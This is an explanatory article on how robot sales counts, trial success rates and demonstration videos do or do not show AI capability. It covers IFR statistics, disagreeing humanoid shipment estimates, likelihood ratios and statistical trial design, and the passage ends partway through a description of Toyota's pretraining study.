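# Measuring Progress in Robotics and Physical Automation as Evidence of AI Capability

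## What is measured when machines do physical work

Robotics is the design, manufacture and use of machines that move themselves or other things under the direction of a program. Factories have used robots for decades, mostly to weld, paint, lift and carry. In the 2020s engineers began to control some robots with neural networks of the kind that power chatbots, and the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, lists AI and autonomy first among its trends for 2026. Sales counts, laboratory scores and records of hours worked used to interest mainly the people who build and buy robots. As a result of these changes, commentators now also cite them as signs of how capable AI has become. How well they show this depends largely on what the machine was doing and who was controlling it.

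### Who controls the robot

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism "with a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. Because "a degree" could mean a little autonomy or a lot, judging AI calls for a stricter definition, in which a robot is autonomous when it senses, decides and acts without a person controlling it during the task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, uses a similar definition.

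A scripted robot falls outside what is being measured. Rivière and Denain give the example of an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A technician typically programs such an arm by guiding it through the positions it should reach, and the arm then repeats them. This works because every frame arrives in the same spot. Most installed industrial robots are scripted. Rivière and Denain put the large majority under "scripted or teleoperated routines" without separating the two, but ISO's definition of an industrial robot requires automatic control, which excludes most machines that a person steers.

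Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance, either throughout or at difficult moments. NEO, a household robot from the company 1X, can unload a dishwasher and water plants, but it did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, according to Fortune (2026). For complicated chores, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over its body and cameras. ISO's glossary classifies a teleoperated arm as a "robotic device", not a full robot. Film of a teleoperated robot is still evidence about its hardware. If a person can empty a dishwasher using the robot's hands, the hands are good enough for the task and only the software is missing.

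Amazon's Vulcan is an autonomous robot with a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of warehouse storage and adjusts its grip to the item, whether a book or a bag of sweets. In the rare cases where it cannot handle something, it signals for a person. This is an example of an intervention, which is any occasion when someone must help, correct or reset a robot meant to work alone.

Many machines mix these arrangements. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, is autonomous only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right place first. The 2025 draft revision of ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* defines a "semi-autonomous mode", in which a program and a person jointly determine the motion. A short video rarely shows which mode the robot was in.

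### From camera image to movement

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. Today it is usually a neural network. Engineers used to train one policy per task, whereas a robot foundation model is trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, often after further training. The most common type is the vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that takes in images and a natural-language instruction and directly generates control commands. This definition excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

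The model π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, shows how this works. As Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe it, the robot runs through a loop:

1. Cameras at the front, on each wrist and sometimes at the rear take pictures. The model also receives up to six recent frames from each camera, and sensors report the positions of the joints.
2. A person gives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen". Either the person or a further network breaks it into smaller ones, such as "open the fridge door".
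3. Software converts the pictures, words and joint positions into lists of numbers. A large network, which has already learned from text and images unrelated to robots, processes them together.
4. A smaller network produces an "action chunk": 50 successive commands for the joints or the gripper, about one second of motion on most of the company's robots. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes. (Many other models divide each direction of movement into 256 steps and pick one, much as a chatbot picks its next word.)
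5. A controller drives the motors towards the commanded positions. After 15 or 25 of the 50 commands a new chunk, computed from newer pictures, takes over.

The robot therefore revises its plan two or three times a second. The shirt keeps slipping off the table while the network computes each chunk of commands. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) describes one remedy, in which the robot keeps moving during the computation. The new chunk starts with commands copied from the movement already under way, so that the two join smoothly.

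The movements come from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of robot challenges explains that someone teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times. Engineers then train a model on the recordings, adjusting the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible given the pictures and the instruction. Text and images are abundant on the internet, but they come without motor commands. Kawaharazuka and colleagues note that good demonstrations are expensive, and that a policy for one robot transfers poorly to a robot with different joints. A model's training data may therefore include a lot about what kitchens contain but very little about how to move things in them.

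### The quantities

The simplest measure is the number of robots built, shipped or installed in a year. Another is the operational stock, the estimated number of robots in use at a given time, which is in the millions worldwide. Neither count measures how well the robots work.

Suppose a robot's performance is tested by having it fold ten shirts. It folds seven properly and gets halfway through the other three. Each attempt takes four minutes, compared with half a minute for a person, and someone steps in twice to untangle a sleeve. The success rate, the share of attempts in which the whole task reaches a stated standard, is 70%. The progress score, which gives partial credit for completed steps, is 85%. The robot works at one eighth of a person's speed, with two interventions in ten attempts. But if both interventions occurred during the seven successful attempts, and the tester counts any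 attempt with an intervention as a failure, the success rate drops to 50% with no change in the robot's behavior.

A progress score of 85% could describe a robot that gets most of the way through every shirt but never finishes one. Ai and colleagues report success rates for making espresso and building boxes but progress scores for slicing a zucchini and taking out the trash, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

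Speed alone is misleading too, because a policy can fail quickly. Physical Intelligence therefore uses throughput, the number of successes per unit of time. In the shirt example, seven successes in 40 minutes is a throughput of about ten an hour. Ai and colleagues report throughput relative to an older specialist model, which is a fair way to compare models but doesn't help compare the robot with a person.

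Cost includes the price of the machine, its upkeep, and the wages of whoever supervises, resets and rescues it.

Testing robots is slower than testing language models, which can answer a stored list of questions for a computer to mark. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that recordings are not enough to test robots, because small errors in movement accumulate and change what happens next, and a good policy is partly one that recovers from them. Testers therefore need either a simulation, which often gets friction and contact wrong, or a real robot and a person to put everything back after each attempt.

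Transfer means performing well with objects, places or tasks absent from the training data. It is the hardest quantity to measure, partly because developers do not always know what the training data contain. Ai and colleagues concede that the breadth of their training data makes it difficult to quantify how novel a test instruction is. Rivière and Denain write, "Unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed."

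Transfer also gives a workable meaning to "narrow" and "general". An ability is narrow if performance holds only over a small range of objects, places and tasks, and becomes more general as that range widens. The welding arm is close to perfect, but only on one joint, at one workstation, doing one job. Vulcan handles a great variety of objects, but only in one kind of place and with a few kinds of movement. A household robot would need to handle a wide range of all three, since its owner will buy new pans and move the furniture. A more general robot is not necessarily more useful. One that managed 60% of chores in any kitchen would be far more general than Vulcan but of no use to a warehouse.

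### From a figure to a claim about AI

Anyone who cites a robot figure as evidence about AI is making a chain of inferences:

figure → performance on a task → physical ability → AI capability at large

A published figure is evidence of a robot's task performance only if it describes the robot's own unaided work. A teleoperator may be off camera, or the company may have published the best of thirty takes. Public rankings have problems too. On RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of policies, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports, under the heading of benchmark hacking, that some teams volunteered as assessors but often left assigned evaluations unfinished.

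A robot can also perform a task well without having the ability that the performance suggests. Rivière and Denain discuss a Physical Intelligence robot that unlocks a door with a key. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it was trained on that particular lock. In *Measuring progress in robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2019) contrasts welding robots with driverless cars. A robot's rate of welds per minute stays the same in the next factory, because the manufacturer can specify and reproduce the conditions. A driverless car's speed on a closed track does not predict how it will perform on another track or in traffic.

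Physical ability is also imperfect evidence of AI capability, because a robot's performance depends on hardware as well as software. According to *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, motors, sensor placement and heat build-up often matter more to a task than the algorithm. A better gripper can raise a score without any change in the AI, and a poor one can hide a good policy. Even when the software is responsible for a result, it may be specialised software. When Anthropic tested its own and other general models on handling objects, most of the skill was in a vision-language-action policy. The models did far better supervising that policy than commanding the arm directly, and the policy did better still without supervision.

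Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that scores on different AI benchmarks correlate strongly enough to combine into one index of general capability. This would make the last inference easier if scores on robot tests also correlate with the rest. Moravec's paradox, the old observation that skills people find effortless are often the hardest to automate, is a reason not to assume that they do.

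### The measure-target confusion

Müller's main complaint is that a benchmark becomes a worse guide to progress in robotics once people aim for better results on it. Researchers want to know about progress, which is the target, and choose a benchmark as the measure. Funders and reviewers then ask for better benchmark results, so work that would advance the field without improving those results goes undone. Müller calls this the "measure-target confusion" and treats it as a case of Campbell's law, which holds that the more a quantitative indicator drives decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

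His evidence from technical fields is two conversations, which he calls anecdotal. In one, a senior speech-recognition researcher said that shared benchmarks had been extremely useful but had also stifled progress, because people designed systems to the test and ignored whatever it left out, such as gestures and facial expressions in video. This happened without anyone cheating. Similarly, a robotics laboratory whose funding depends on how fast its robot folds one brand of T-shirt will reasonably train the robot on that brand.

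Müller goes too far when he writes that "performance on a benchmark is performance on the benchmark only" and denies that it supports any inference to other contexts. His own welding robot is a counterexample. He later takes the milder position that progress on a good measure implies at least some progress towards the target, and that the closeness of the measure to the target is crucial. That seems right, but it requires a way to express closeness, and his remedy of combining better benchmarks, real-life testing and qualitative judgment does not supply one.

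### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory does. Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation, such as a published figure. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The odds on H after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against H.

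An observer might give a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that a robot can fold laundry in most homes. The company then releases an edited video of flawless folding. Such a video is very likely if the claim is true, say 90%, but a company whose robot works only on its own table could probably produce one too, say 60%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the observer should move from 20% to about 27%. If outsiders instead watch the robot succeed, uncut, in ten homes it has never been in, the probabilities might be 70% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. The ratio is then 14, and the observer should move from 20% to about 78%. These numbers are invented, but the lesson does not depend on them. The video is weak evidence, even though it was the more likely observation if the claim is true, because it was also likely if the claim is false.

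Once laboratories train for a particular test, a high score is weaker evidence of wider ability because it becomes likely whether or not that ability exists. The denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a high score without the ability, rises, and the ratio falls towards 1.

A likelihood ratio also applies only to a particular observation and hypothesis. The ten-home trial is strong evidence that this robot can fold laundry in most homes, weaker evidence that it could learn to cook, and still weaker evidence that AI in general has advanced. Ratios from several observations can be multiplied together only if the observations are independent. Ten videos from one laboratory, with the same table and shirts, are much weaker evidence than ten independent observations, because anything that makes one video misleading probably affects the others.

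## Counts of robots made, shipped and installed

The most widely quoted robot statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11% from 2024, and that the operational stock rose 9% to a record 5 million. Shipments of professional service robots, such as warehouse carts and restaurant waiters, rose 24% to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics (IFR, 2026).

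The installation figure is close to a true count. The stock is an estimate that rests on an assumption about how long robots last.

### How IFR arrives at its figures

In *World Robotics 2025*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, meant for industrial automation (Müller, 2025). "Reprogrammable" means that its motions can be changed without physical alterations, and "multipurpose" means that it can be adapted to a different application with physical alterations. IFR classifies robots by the arrangement of their joints, by industry and by application, such as spot welding or palletizing. It doesn't classify them by control software, so an arm that repeats one programmed weld and an arm controlled by a robot foundation model each count as one robot.

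Some of IFR's counting rules are odd. IFR leaves out equipment that only loads a machine tool or assembles circuit boards, but includes the arms that move wafers in chip plants, because those arms have their own control system. It counts a robot bartender with an industrial arm in both the industrial and the service statistics. If a wheeled platform carries an arm, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot, so one machine is counted as two. It excludes teleoperated manipulators from the industrial figures but includes some of them in the service figures.

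Nearly every robot supplier in the world reports its numbers to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), either directly or through a national association. Many report shipments rather than installations, which the IFR accepts as a compromise. A robot shipped in December may sit in a warehouse until spring, or a reseller may export it without the maker's knowledge. Some robots are therefore counted in the wrong year or country, but this hardly affects the world total over several years.

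The stock is much less certain, since nobody counts the robots in use. Japan's robot association reports its own figure. For every other country, IFR adds up the past 12 years of installations, which assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years. Christopher Müller cites a pilot study in 2000 that suggested a life closer to 15 years, but he expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five. IFR's annual installation figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to a little over 2.7 million, so if robots lasted only five years, the stock would be not much more than half the published 5 million.

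Robot density is the robot stock per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR's new world average is 152, with South Korea at 1,066, Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469. The employee count is the weak point of this measure. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China at 470, third in the world and ahead of Germany and Japan. A year later, IFR adopted updated labor data from China's statistics bureau and put the country at 166, in 22nd place, although its density had risen 17% when measured with the new data. In the same edition, the world average fell from 162 to 132, even though the number of robots had grown. South Korea's density has since dropped from 1,220 to 1,066, and new employment data seem a likelier cause than a one-eighth fall in its robot stock.

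### Flat years

Annual robot installations have stalled twice in the past decade. IFR's *World Robotics Report* (2022) gives 517,385 for 2021, 31% above 2020 and 22% above the previous record, set in 2018, so installations fell from about 424,000 in 2018 to about 395,000 in 2020. They peaked again in 2022, and IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports 542,000 for 2024, 2% below that peak.

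Robot learning advanced between 2022 and 2024, as researchers connected robots to large language models. In 2023 Google DeepMind published RT-2 and introduced the term "vision-language-action model", and in 2024 Physical Intelligence released π0, the ancestor of π0.7. Anyone judging robots' abilities by installations would have concluded that they stopped improving in those years. Factories were still buying older technology, and they buy it when they build or refit production lines.

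IFR's estimate of the robot stock still rose 9% in 2024. This was almost inevitable under IFR's method, because the estimate rises whenever factories install more robots than they did 12 years earlier. It can therefore keep reaching new highs through several years of falling sales.

The recovery in 2025 was very uneven. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that China installed 59% of the year's new robots, while installations in the European Union fell 11%. China's share in 2024 was 54%, or 295,000 robots. The world total in 2025 was just over 600,000, so China installed about 355,000, and its increase of some 60,000 made up nearly all of the world's increase. All other countries combined installed about 247,000 robots in both years. Among them, the United States installed 38,000 in 2025, up 11% after a 9% fall the year before, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns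 to Double Digit Growth* (2026). European and American manufacturers can buy largely the same robots, so better robots cannot be the main reason installations rose in the United States and fell in the European Union.

### Four counts of the same humanoids

Humanoids are a newer product, and counts of them, which come mostly from market research firms, are much less reliable. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipped worldwide, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026). China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims that Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which is more than any of the three firms counted worldwide.

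Figures for individual makers help show where the counts disagree. The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, are both Chinese. TechNode (2026) gives the maker totals behind the count of 19,100. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting AgiBot's and Unitree's robots.

| Who counted | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
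| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Chinese alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese vendors only) | – | – | – |

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint disagree mainly about how many robots the two leaders shipped. Their figures are otherwise nearly the same, and they rank the top five makers in the same order, according to a Forbes article that Counterpoint Research excerpts on its site. IDC has the lowest figure for Unitree but counts twice as many robots from makers other than the two leaders as the other firms do, so it probably covers more companies or accepts more kinds of machine. The two leaders hold about three quarters of the market in Counterpoint's figures and little more than half in IDC's.

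Different definitions of "humanoid" could easily produce gaps of this size. CGTN (2026) reports IDC's finding that AgiBot, the market leader, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size. A research firm that excluded small models would therefore count three quarters fewer AgiBot shipments. Wheeled robots are also hard to classify. Counterpoint ranks Galbot third among humanoid makers, and one of the robots Galbot launched this year for factories and warehouses is a pair of arms on a wheeled base.

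Firms can also differ over what counts as a shipment. Morgan Stanley's forecast for the Chinese market counts only sales to outside customers, excluding prototypes, pre-order trials and robots for the maker's own use, according to a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). This could exclude many robots, because makers in a young industry keep many for training and testing. Makers also publish their own numbers. IDC ranked AgiBot first for 2025, but Unitree then announced that it had shipped over 5,500 robots, which would have put it ahead.

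Different definitions may not fully explain why the firms' counts differ, because the firms also disagree about growth. IDC's increase of 432% implies about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025, fewer than the 5,100 that Smart Analytics Global counted for the same months. A year later, IDC's total exceeded Smart Analytics Global's by nearly 6,000. Either the market shifted towards machines that only IDC includes, or at least one firm is missing many robots. IDC tells potential clients that market data are fragmented and lack a standard benchmark, but it sells such a benchmark and so has a commercial interest in saying this.

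The alliance's figure deserves the least weight, because ChinaTechNews gives no method or breakdown for it and an alliance for humanoid applications presumably has an interest in reporting large numbers. It seems safe to conclude that shipments grew roughly four- or fivefold in a year and that Chinese makers accounted for at least 95% of them. The total number shipped is uncertain by several thousand robots either way.

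Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of over 38,000, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). AgiBot's share fell from over 43% in the first half to 28.8%, while UBTECH's rose from 4.4% to 19.8%. Changes this large within a few months mean that the market depends on a handful of large orders.

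### Where the humanoids went

Counterpoint's breakdown by use is more informative than its total. Over 60% of the humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to research, education and data collection. Service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or working in unstaffed pharmacies, accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%. Out of 22,000 humanoids, about 2,900 were therefore for factories and 1,100 for warehouses. Factories install roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

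TechNode's report seems to contradict this, putting "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70% of shipments. Both can be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for shows, a business in which Counterpoint finds AgiBot's small X2 model widely used. IDC's figures are closer to Counterpoint's, with labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers receiving about 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

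A humanoid performing on stage needs balance and good motors, but engineers can prepare its routine in advance and inspect the floor. Robots bought for data collection mostly record training demonstrations, which developers need because the robots cannot yet do the tasks. A rise in these purchases shows that someone is investing in future ability, not that the robots already have it.

The mix of uses is changing slowly. IDC (2026) put over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and described their purpose as demonstration, interaction and "technology validation". According to ПРАЙМ's account of Counterpoint's release, service uses in shops, theme parks and public transport had become a new source of growth by the third quarter of 2026. Factories are further behind. Counterpoint Research, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in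 2025*, expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics together had 18% in the first half of 2026, so that share would have to quadruple in little more than a year. MERICS, a German research institute on China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans".

### Doubling every six months

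In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate for Epoch AI how many robots of each type the world produced in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Produced in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
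| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

Production is growing fastest for the types of robot made in the smallest numbers. Robotic arms do far more useful work than humanoids, but their production takes eight years to double.

A doubling time of six months means that production quadruples every year. From 16,000 in 2025 it would reach 64,000 in 2026, 256,000 in 2027, and so on:

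16,000 × 4⁶ ≈ 65.5 million in 2031

Denain and Rivière extrapolate to "a world with" about 75 million humanoids in 2031. This is probably a running total rather than one year's output, because their figure for wheeled robots, 593 million, is over five times the output that a 42-month doubling time would give for 2031 alone.

To reach the trend's figure of 64,000 for 2026, makers would have to add 26,000 in the last quarter to the 38,000 that Counterpoint counted in the first nine months, about 60% more than in the third quarter. In August Counterpoint expected just over 50,000 for the year, and Smart Analytics Global projected 60,000. These are shipments, whereas the trend is in production, and a maker that fills its own training center or builds up inventory produces more than it ships. Judged by the alliance's count of 30,000 by June, the trend would look comfortably on course. Its starting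 point is also uncertain. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted only about 13,000 humanoids in 2025.

Small differences in this year's count lead to large differences in the forecast. If the fourth quarter of 2026 only equals the third, the year's total will be 54,000, which is 16% below the trend. Growth at that slightly slower rate would lead to about 24 million humanoids in 2031 instead of 65 million. No existing count is accurate enough to show which growth rate is right.

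Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend for two reasons. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots "can't do much genuinely useful work", so current demand is a poor guide to demand for productive machines. Denain and Rivière still count the trend as some evidence, since humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage and makers have not yet invested much in automated production. They have more confidence in the quadruped trend, since customers buy those robots for inspection, security and surveillance.

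Their analysis of parts is an even better reason to doubt the trend. Each major joint in a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Their reference design has six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. The six-month trend passes that number in 2028. The two researchers expect reducer production to at least quadruple by 2030. But even if demand became practically unlimited at the end of 2027, they consider only 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and think that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The simple extrapolation gives 16 million for 2030.

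### Why companies buy robots

A company buys a robot when it expects to save more than it spends, and most of that calculation has nothing to do with AI. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and install and does one person's job. If that person costs the employer $50,000 a year, the robot pays for itself in two years, and if the person costs $10,000, it takes ten. Should wages in the second factory double, the payback time falls to five years and the owner may well order the robot, although the robot is the same as before. (The figures are invented.)

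Lower prices can also raise sales without any improvement in what robots can do. Chinese makers sell quadrupeds for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics, with the cheapest at about $1,600, and that alone would have multiplied sales. The average price of a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, according to IDC's figures in Koetsier's article. Part of this drop could come from a shift towards smaller models, in which case the price of any given robot fell by less.

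Government policy also affects demand for robots. British factories installed a record 3,800 industrial robots in 2023, which IFR attributes to a tax credit, the "super-deduction", that was coming to an end. They installed 2,500 the year after. Robotics is central to China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Chinese government data centers are also among the buyers of humanoids. Industrial cycles affect demand as well. In Canada, the car industry takes almost half of all new robots, so the national figure rises and falls with the investment plans of a few carmakers.

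A shortage of workers can raise robot sales even when wages and prices don't change. The International Federation of Robotics lists relief from labor shortages among the main benefits of robots. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that aging makes automation more profitable because it leaves industry short of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in production. In their data, countries that aged faster adopted more robots. This fits the high robot densities of South Korea, Germany and Japan, although those countries also have large car or electronics industries, which buy the most robots.

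Acemoglu and Restrepo also found more innovation in automation where populations aged faster. So aging can lead to more robots and, later, better ones. Because demand for robots drives both changes, the number of robots may rise along with their quality without being a good measure of it.

### Inferring ability from sales

A count is good evidence that an industry can manufacture a machine and find buyers for it. Repeat purchases also suggest that the machine works. Carmakers have bought welding arms for decades, and they would not have continued if the arms failed at welding. Amazon's continued expansion of its warehouse fleet is similar evidence for the tasks those robots do. However many robots are bought, these purchases are evidence of reliability only at a narrow job. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots produced in 2025 are vacuum cleaners, and a household's experience with one shows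 only whether it can clean floors.

Shipments of 22,000 humanoids in six months would be unsurprising whether or not humanoids can do ordinary factory work without help, because falling prices, state support, curious researchers and a fashion for robot shows could raise sales even if they can't. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the total should hardly change anyone's mind.

The breakdown by use is better evidence of capability than the total, and it suggests less progress. If humanoids could replace factory workers at $30,000 each, manufacturers would have good reason to outbid theaters and universities for them, and most of the supply should be going to factories, but only 13% is. Such a low share is much more likely if the robots cannot yet do the work. It is not conclusive, because even a capable robot has to pass safety checks and fit into an existing production line,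 and both take time. But a steep rise in the factory share, with repeat orders from customers that receive no subsidy and have no stake in the maker, would be stronger evidence of progress than another doubling of the total.

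## Success rates in controlled trials

Sales figures do not measure how well a robot does its job, and most people judge that from videos. A company that films its robot folding laundry controls everything the viewer sees. It can cut the moment when an employee freed a sleeve, play the video at four times normal speed, or keep the teleoperator out of the frame. It can also film with the same table, shirt and lamp that its engineers used when they recorded the training demonstrations.

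One uncut shot with a clock in view rules out cuts and speeding up. Discarded attempts are harder to rule out, because nobody can count films that the company never released. A robot that succeeds once in five attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes, and in thirty takes success is almost certain:

1 − 0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.999

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* how much selecting the best results can add to a score. Their team came second in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which policies control a simulated robot through household tasks. In ordinary test runs, their system succeeded in 40.9% of attempts. Taking the best past result for each task raised the figure to 55.2%, and taking the best for each starting arrangement of each task raised it to 79.5%. The past runs came from different versions of the system, so luck does not explain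 the whole increase. The team labels both figures as cherry-picked, and the rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid entrants to assemble results this way, though no such rule applies to promotional films.

### How to run a fair trial

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) uses one of the most careful protocols in robotics. "Large behavior model" is the team's term for a robot foundation model.

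Before the robot moves, the testers choose the task and the objects and write down what counts as success. "Fold the shirt" is too vague, since one tester might accept a crooked sleeve that another would reject. Toyota's testers answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each real attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. They used the share of milestones reached as a progress score. In simulation, a program scores the attempt, and might check whether the center of the apple is close enough to the center of the bin.

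Starting positions should vary, because a policy can memorize a single arrangement, but all the policies in a comparison should be tested on the same ones. The Toyota team prepared 50 arrangements for each real-world task, many of them generated at random in simulation. Before each attempt, the tester moved the objects until they matched a transparent picture of the arrangement laid over the live camera image.

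For each arrangement, the team then ran all the policies in random order so that changing afternoon light would not favor any of them. The tester did not know which policy was running. This mattered because the tester also decided when to end a real attempt, and someone hoping for a good result might wait longer.

Scoring errors still occur. Other people checked about 27% of the team's nearly 2,700 real attempts and disagreed with the original success score in 2.3% of those. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between policies that succeed half the time, but they would invalidate a test meant to show that a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts.

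### How many attempts are enough

A robot that succeeds in eight of ten attempts has a measured success rate of 80%. Its true rate, the share it would achieve over endless attempts under the same conditions, could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it, using a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of trials. Wilson's formula is a common choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

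Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many attempts.

Comparing two policies is even harder. If both have a true success rate of 65% and each makes ten attempts, one will beat the other by three or more successes about 24% of the time. Eight successes for a new policy and five for the old one are therefore very little evidence that the new policy is better.

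High reliability demands the most attempts. Suppose a robot has made n attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 attempts with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 attempts with no failures, or about 475 with one failure. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures.

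These bounds apply only to the conditions tested. If a robot succeeds in all three hundred attempts at one table, its failure rate in unfamiliar homes is still unknown. For warehouse robots, months of daily work provide better evidence of reliability than any trial.

### Twenty steps in a row

Chores consist of many steps, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation* describes tasks that often involve dozens of skills. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that they succeed or fail independently, and that any failure ruins the whole task. The success rate for the task is then the success rate for one step raised to the twentieth power:

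0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A modest improvement in each step, from 95% to 99%, more than doubles the success rate for the whole task. The jump can look like a breakthrough to anyone who sees only the final figure.

A robot that can recover from errors is much more likely to complete a long task. If it succeeds at a step with probability p and repairs a failed step with probability r, the step ends well with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95% and half of all failures repaired, a 20-step task succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 36% without repairs.

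Retrying often fails because the policy repeats its mistake. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes a robot that makes pour-over coffee in about four minutes. When the robot failed at one of two filter-handling steps, retrying with the ordinary policy succeeded in only 14 of 100 trials for one step and 8 of 100 for the other. Adding a small network that took the robot's recent movements into account raised these to 94 and 82. In the 20-step example, with p still at 95%, increasing the repair rate from 14% to 94% raises the overall success rate from 42% to 94%.

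The gain was much smaller over whole tasks. The group's full correction system, which also uses a vision-language model to diagnose what went wrong, raised success on BEHAVIOR's 100 tasks from 40.6% to 45.4%. Presumably it missed many failures or detected them too late to undo.

### Toyota's test of pretraining

The Toyota team used its protocol to test an assumption behind robot foundation models, which is that training on many tasks makes a policy better at each one. It trained a model on nearly 1,700 hours of demonstrations, about 545 of them from its own 532 tasks and the rest from public collections. It then compared three kinds of policy:

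- the pretrained model with no further training
- the same model after further training on demonstrations of the test task
- a single-task policy with the same design, trained only on those demonstrations

All the policies controlled a pair of robot arms at a table. The study included 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones, generally with 50 real or 200 simulated attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition.

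Three of the eight real-world tasks, such as turning a mug the right way up, were short and had appeared in the pretraining data. The other five were long and new. In one, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from its holder and unsheathe it, slice the apple, then wipe the knife and put it away. In some trials the team also changed the conditions by adding unfamiliar objects and clutter, moving to another robot station or, in simulation, altering the lighting, colors and textures.

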